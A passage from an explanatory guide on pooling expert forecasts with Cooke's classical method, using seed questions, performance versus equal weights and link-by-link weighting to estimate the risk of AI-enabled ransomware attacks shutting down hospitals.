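- Attempts: how many hospitals will ransomware gangs list as victims on their websites in the next three months?
- Success and damage: what median dwell time will Mandiant give in its next yearly report?
- The whole chain: how many nationally significant incidents will the NCSC count in the year to August 2027?

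The organiser can answer the capability question in days, but the NCSC's count will take most of a year. Questions about attempts are the hardest to answer reliably, because a gang's list of victims leaves out those who paid quietly and attacks that failed.

The answers to seed questions about AI also tend to have a common cause. If a much better model comes out, the agent's success rate, the number of known vulnerabilities and the number of victims could all rise at once. A well-calibrated panellist who didn't foresee the release would then get all of those questions wrong. Calleo estimates that 21 related seed questions in a study of political violence were equivalent to only about 11 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to no more than about 15 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations with strongly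 related seed questions, a test based on the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. An organiser should therefore include some questions that AI progress hardly affects, such as how long hospitals take to restore their systems after a power cut.

### Whether performance weights help

It is worth looking for better panellists, because fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies that used Cooke's method were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert elicitation*). Credentials are a poor guide to which experts are accurate, and Hemming and colleagues consider past performance on similar questions the best guide.

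Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies when researchers tested them on the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to an earlier set of similar results because the measure of success was the same formula that had produced the weights, which gives performance weights an advantage in the comparison.

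A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and checks them on the rest. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, did this for 14 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke tested the 33 later studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, and performance weights did better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result that strong would happen about one time in a thousand.

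On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted pool was only about 75% as statistically accurate as the equal-weighted one, but it was twice as informative. It scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower. A hospital planning for rare disasters might reasonably prefer the equal-weighted pool's wider ranges, which contain the true value more reliably.

Later results suggest that performance weighting provides the smaller part of the benefit. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared methods on data from 530 experts, using an equal-weighted combination of their single best guesses as the baseline. Averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on this baseline by 46%, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Asking people for ranges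 therefore brought about 70% of the gain, and it requires no seed questions.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote several of the favourable studies, but other researchers' results are mixed. Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights could improve an IDEA panel's answers but were not guaranteed to. In Calleo's simulations, simple performance weights cut forecasting error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. When the software also chose the cut-off that gave the pool the best score, it put almost all the weight on one or two people, and most of the gain disappeared. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to groups of language models. Equal averaging did well when all the models were good, and the weights helped most when some were unreliable.

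*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments. Ten seed questions can expose someone like Faye but can't reliably rank two competent people. For a panel of eight to twelve, it makes sense to report the equal-weight answer first and use performance weights as a check, showing readers both answers if they are far apart.

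### Weighting each link separately

Someone can be a good judge of AI agents and a poor judge of criminals, so an organiser may want to give different weights on each link of the threat chain. In the invented hospital example, researchers gave 0.9 for capability, 0.6 for an attempt and 0.4 for success and damage. Practitioners gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a weight of 0.8 for researchers on capability and 0.8 for practitioners on the other two links, the pooled estimates are:

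- capability: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82
- attempt: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36
- success and damage: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

The product is 4.7%, compared with 11.6% from averaging the two groups' end results. The weights explain only part of the difference, because pooling link by link with equal weights gives 7.9%.

Averaging the end results and pooling the links separately give different answers because the researchers' estimates are higher on every link. Averaging the end results amounts to assuming that one group is right about everything, with a 50% chance for each group. Pooling the links separately allows for the possibility that the researchers are right about capability and the practitioners are right about attacks. Averaging the end results is more appropriate if one underlying belief drives all of a group's answers, such as a belief that AI changes everything quickly,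 while pooling by link is more appropriate if the three answers rest on separate knowledge. Murray and colleagues drew all the numbers for each run of their simulation from a single expert, which kept each expert's answers together.

The answer also changes with the weights.

| Weights | Capability | Attempt | Success and damage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on every link | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 7.9% |
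| 0.6 to the presumed experts on each link | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 6.8% |
| 0.8 to the presumed experts on each link | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 4.7% |
| The same, but equal on capability | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 4.0% |
| The same, but equal on success and damage | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 7.4% |
| All the weight to the presumed experts | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 to the other profession on each link | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 10.6% |

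Replacing the 0.8 weighting on capability with equal weights changes the total by less than one percentage point. Switching to equal weights on the last link changes it by almost three points, because the groups differ most there. An organiser with time to test only one set of weights should test the last link's.

The 0.8 is a guess based on job titles, and it needs evidence as much as the estimates do. Familiarity with a subject doesn't always make people better forecasters. In the laboratory trial with novices, virologists made the least accurate predictions, although the groups were small. Before using unequal weights, an organiser should check that researchers did better on seed questions about agents and that practitioners did better on those about intrusions. There may never be enough good seed questions about attempts to check this. In that case, equal weights are easier to defend,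 and the organiser can publish a table like this one to show how much the results depend on the weights.

### When to report two views

Sometimes the pooled estimate doesn't represent the view of anyone on the panel. For the hardest task in the workshop, the five final estimates averaged 58%, but none fell between 38% and 70%. Murray and colleagues traced the split to a disagreement over whether success on puzzles shows anything about real attacks, which averaging can't resolve.

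The organiser can ask two panellists who disagree to answer on each other's assumptions, to find out whether they disagree about one fact or have incompatible models. Suppose one panellist says 20% and a practitioner says 2%. If the practitioner would also say 20% on the assumption that criminals could run a capable agent on their own machines, the dispute is about that one fact, and the panel can estimate its probability and pool the answers as usual. If the practitioner still says 2%, the two have different pictures of how attacks work, and the report should give both estimates, each with its reasoning and the names or number of people who hold it.

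A decision-maker may still need to act on one number, but its exact value often doesn't matter. Suppose a health service could prevent a $500 million loss by spending $10 million on backup systems. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a shutdown is above 2%. Every pooled answer above, from 2.7% to 11.6%, exceeds that threshold, although the practitioners' own 1.5% does not. The weights are worth arguing about only when they could change the decision, as they could if the systems cost $25 million. The threshold would then be 5%, which falls between the pooled answers of 4.7% and 6.8%.

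The report should also name a finding that would help decide between the two views. An experiment can give a clear answer much sooner than waiting for attacks, which could take years. Suppose one side expects a freely downloadable agent to succeed in 20% of attempts on a copy of a hospital network with its security staff on duty, and the other expects 2%. If the agent fails all 20 of 20 attempts, the result favours the second view by about 58 to 1. If it succeeds in three of the 20, the result favours the first by about 32 to 1. Both sides should agree beforehand on the model, the network and the number of attempts, and write down what probability they would give after each result, so that nobody can reinterpret the outcome.

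The panel should also set a date for new estimates, such as 1 July 2027, and move it earlier if the test finishes sooner or someone releases a downloadable model that clearly outperforms the one tested. The same people should answer the same questions, again privately and before any discussion.
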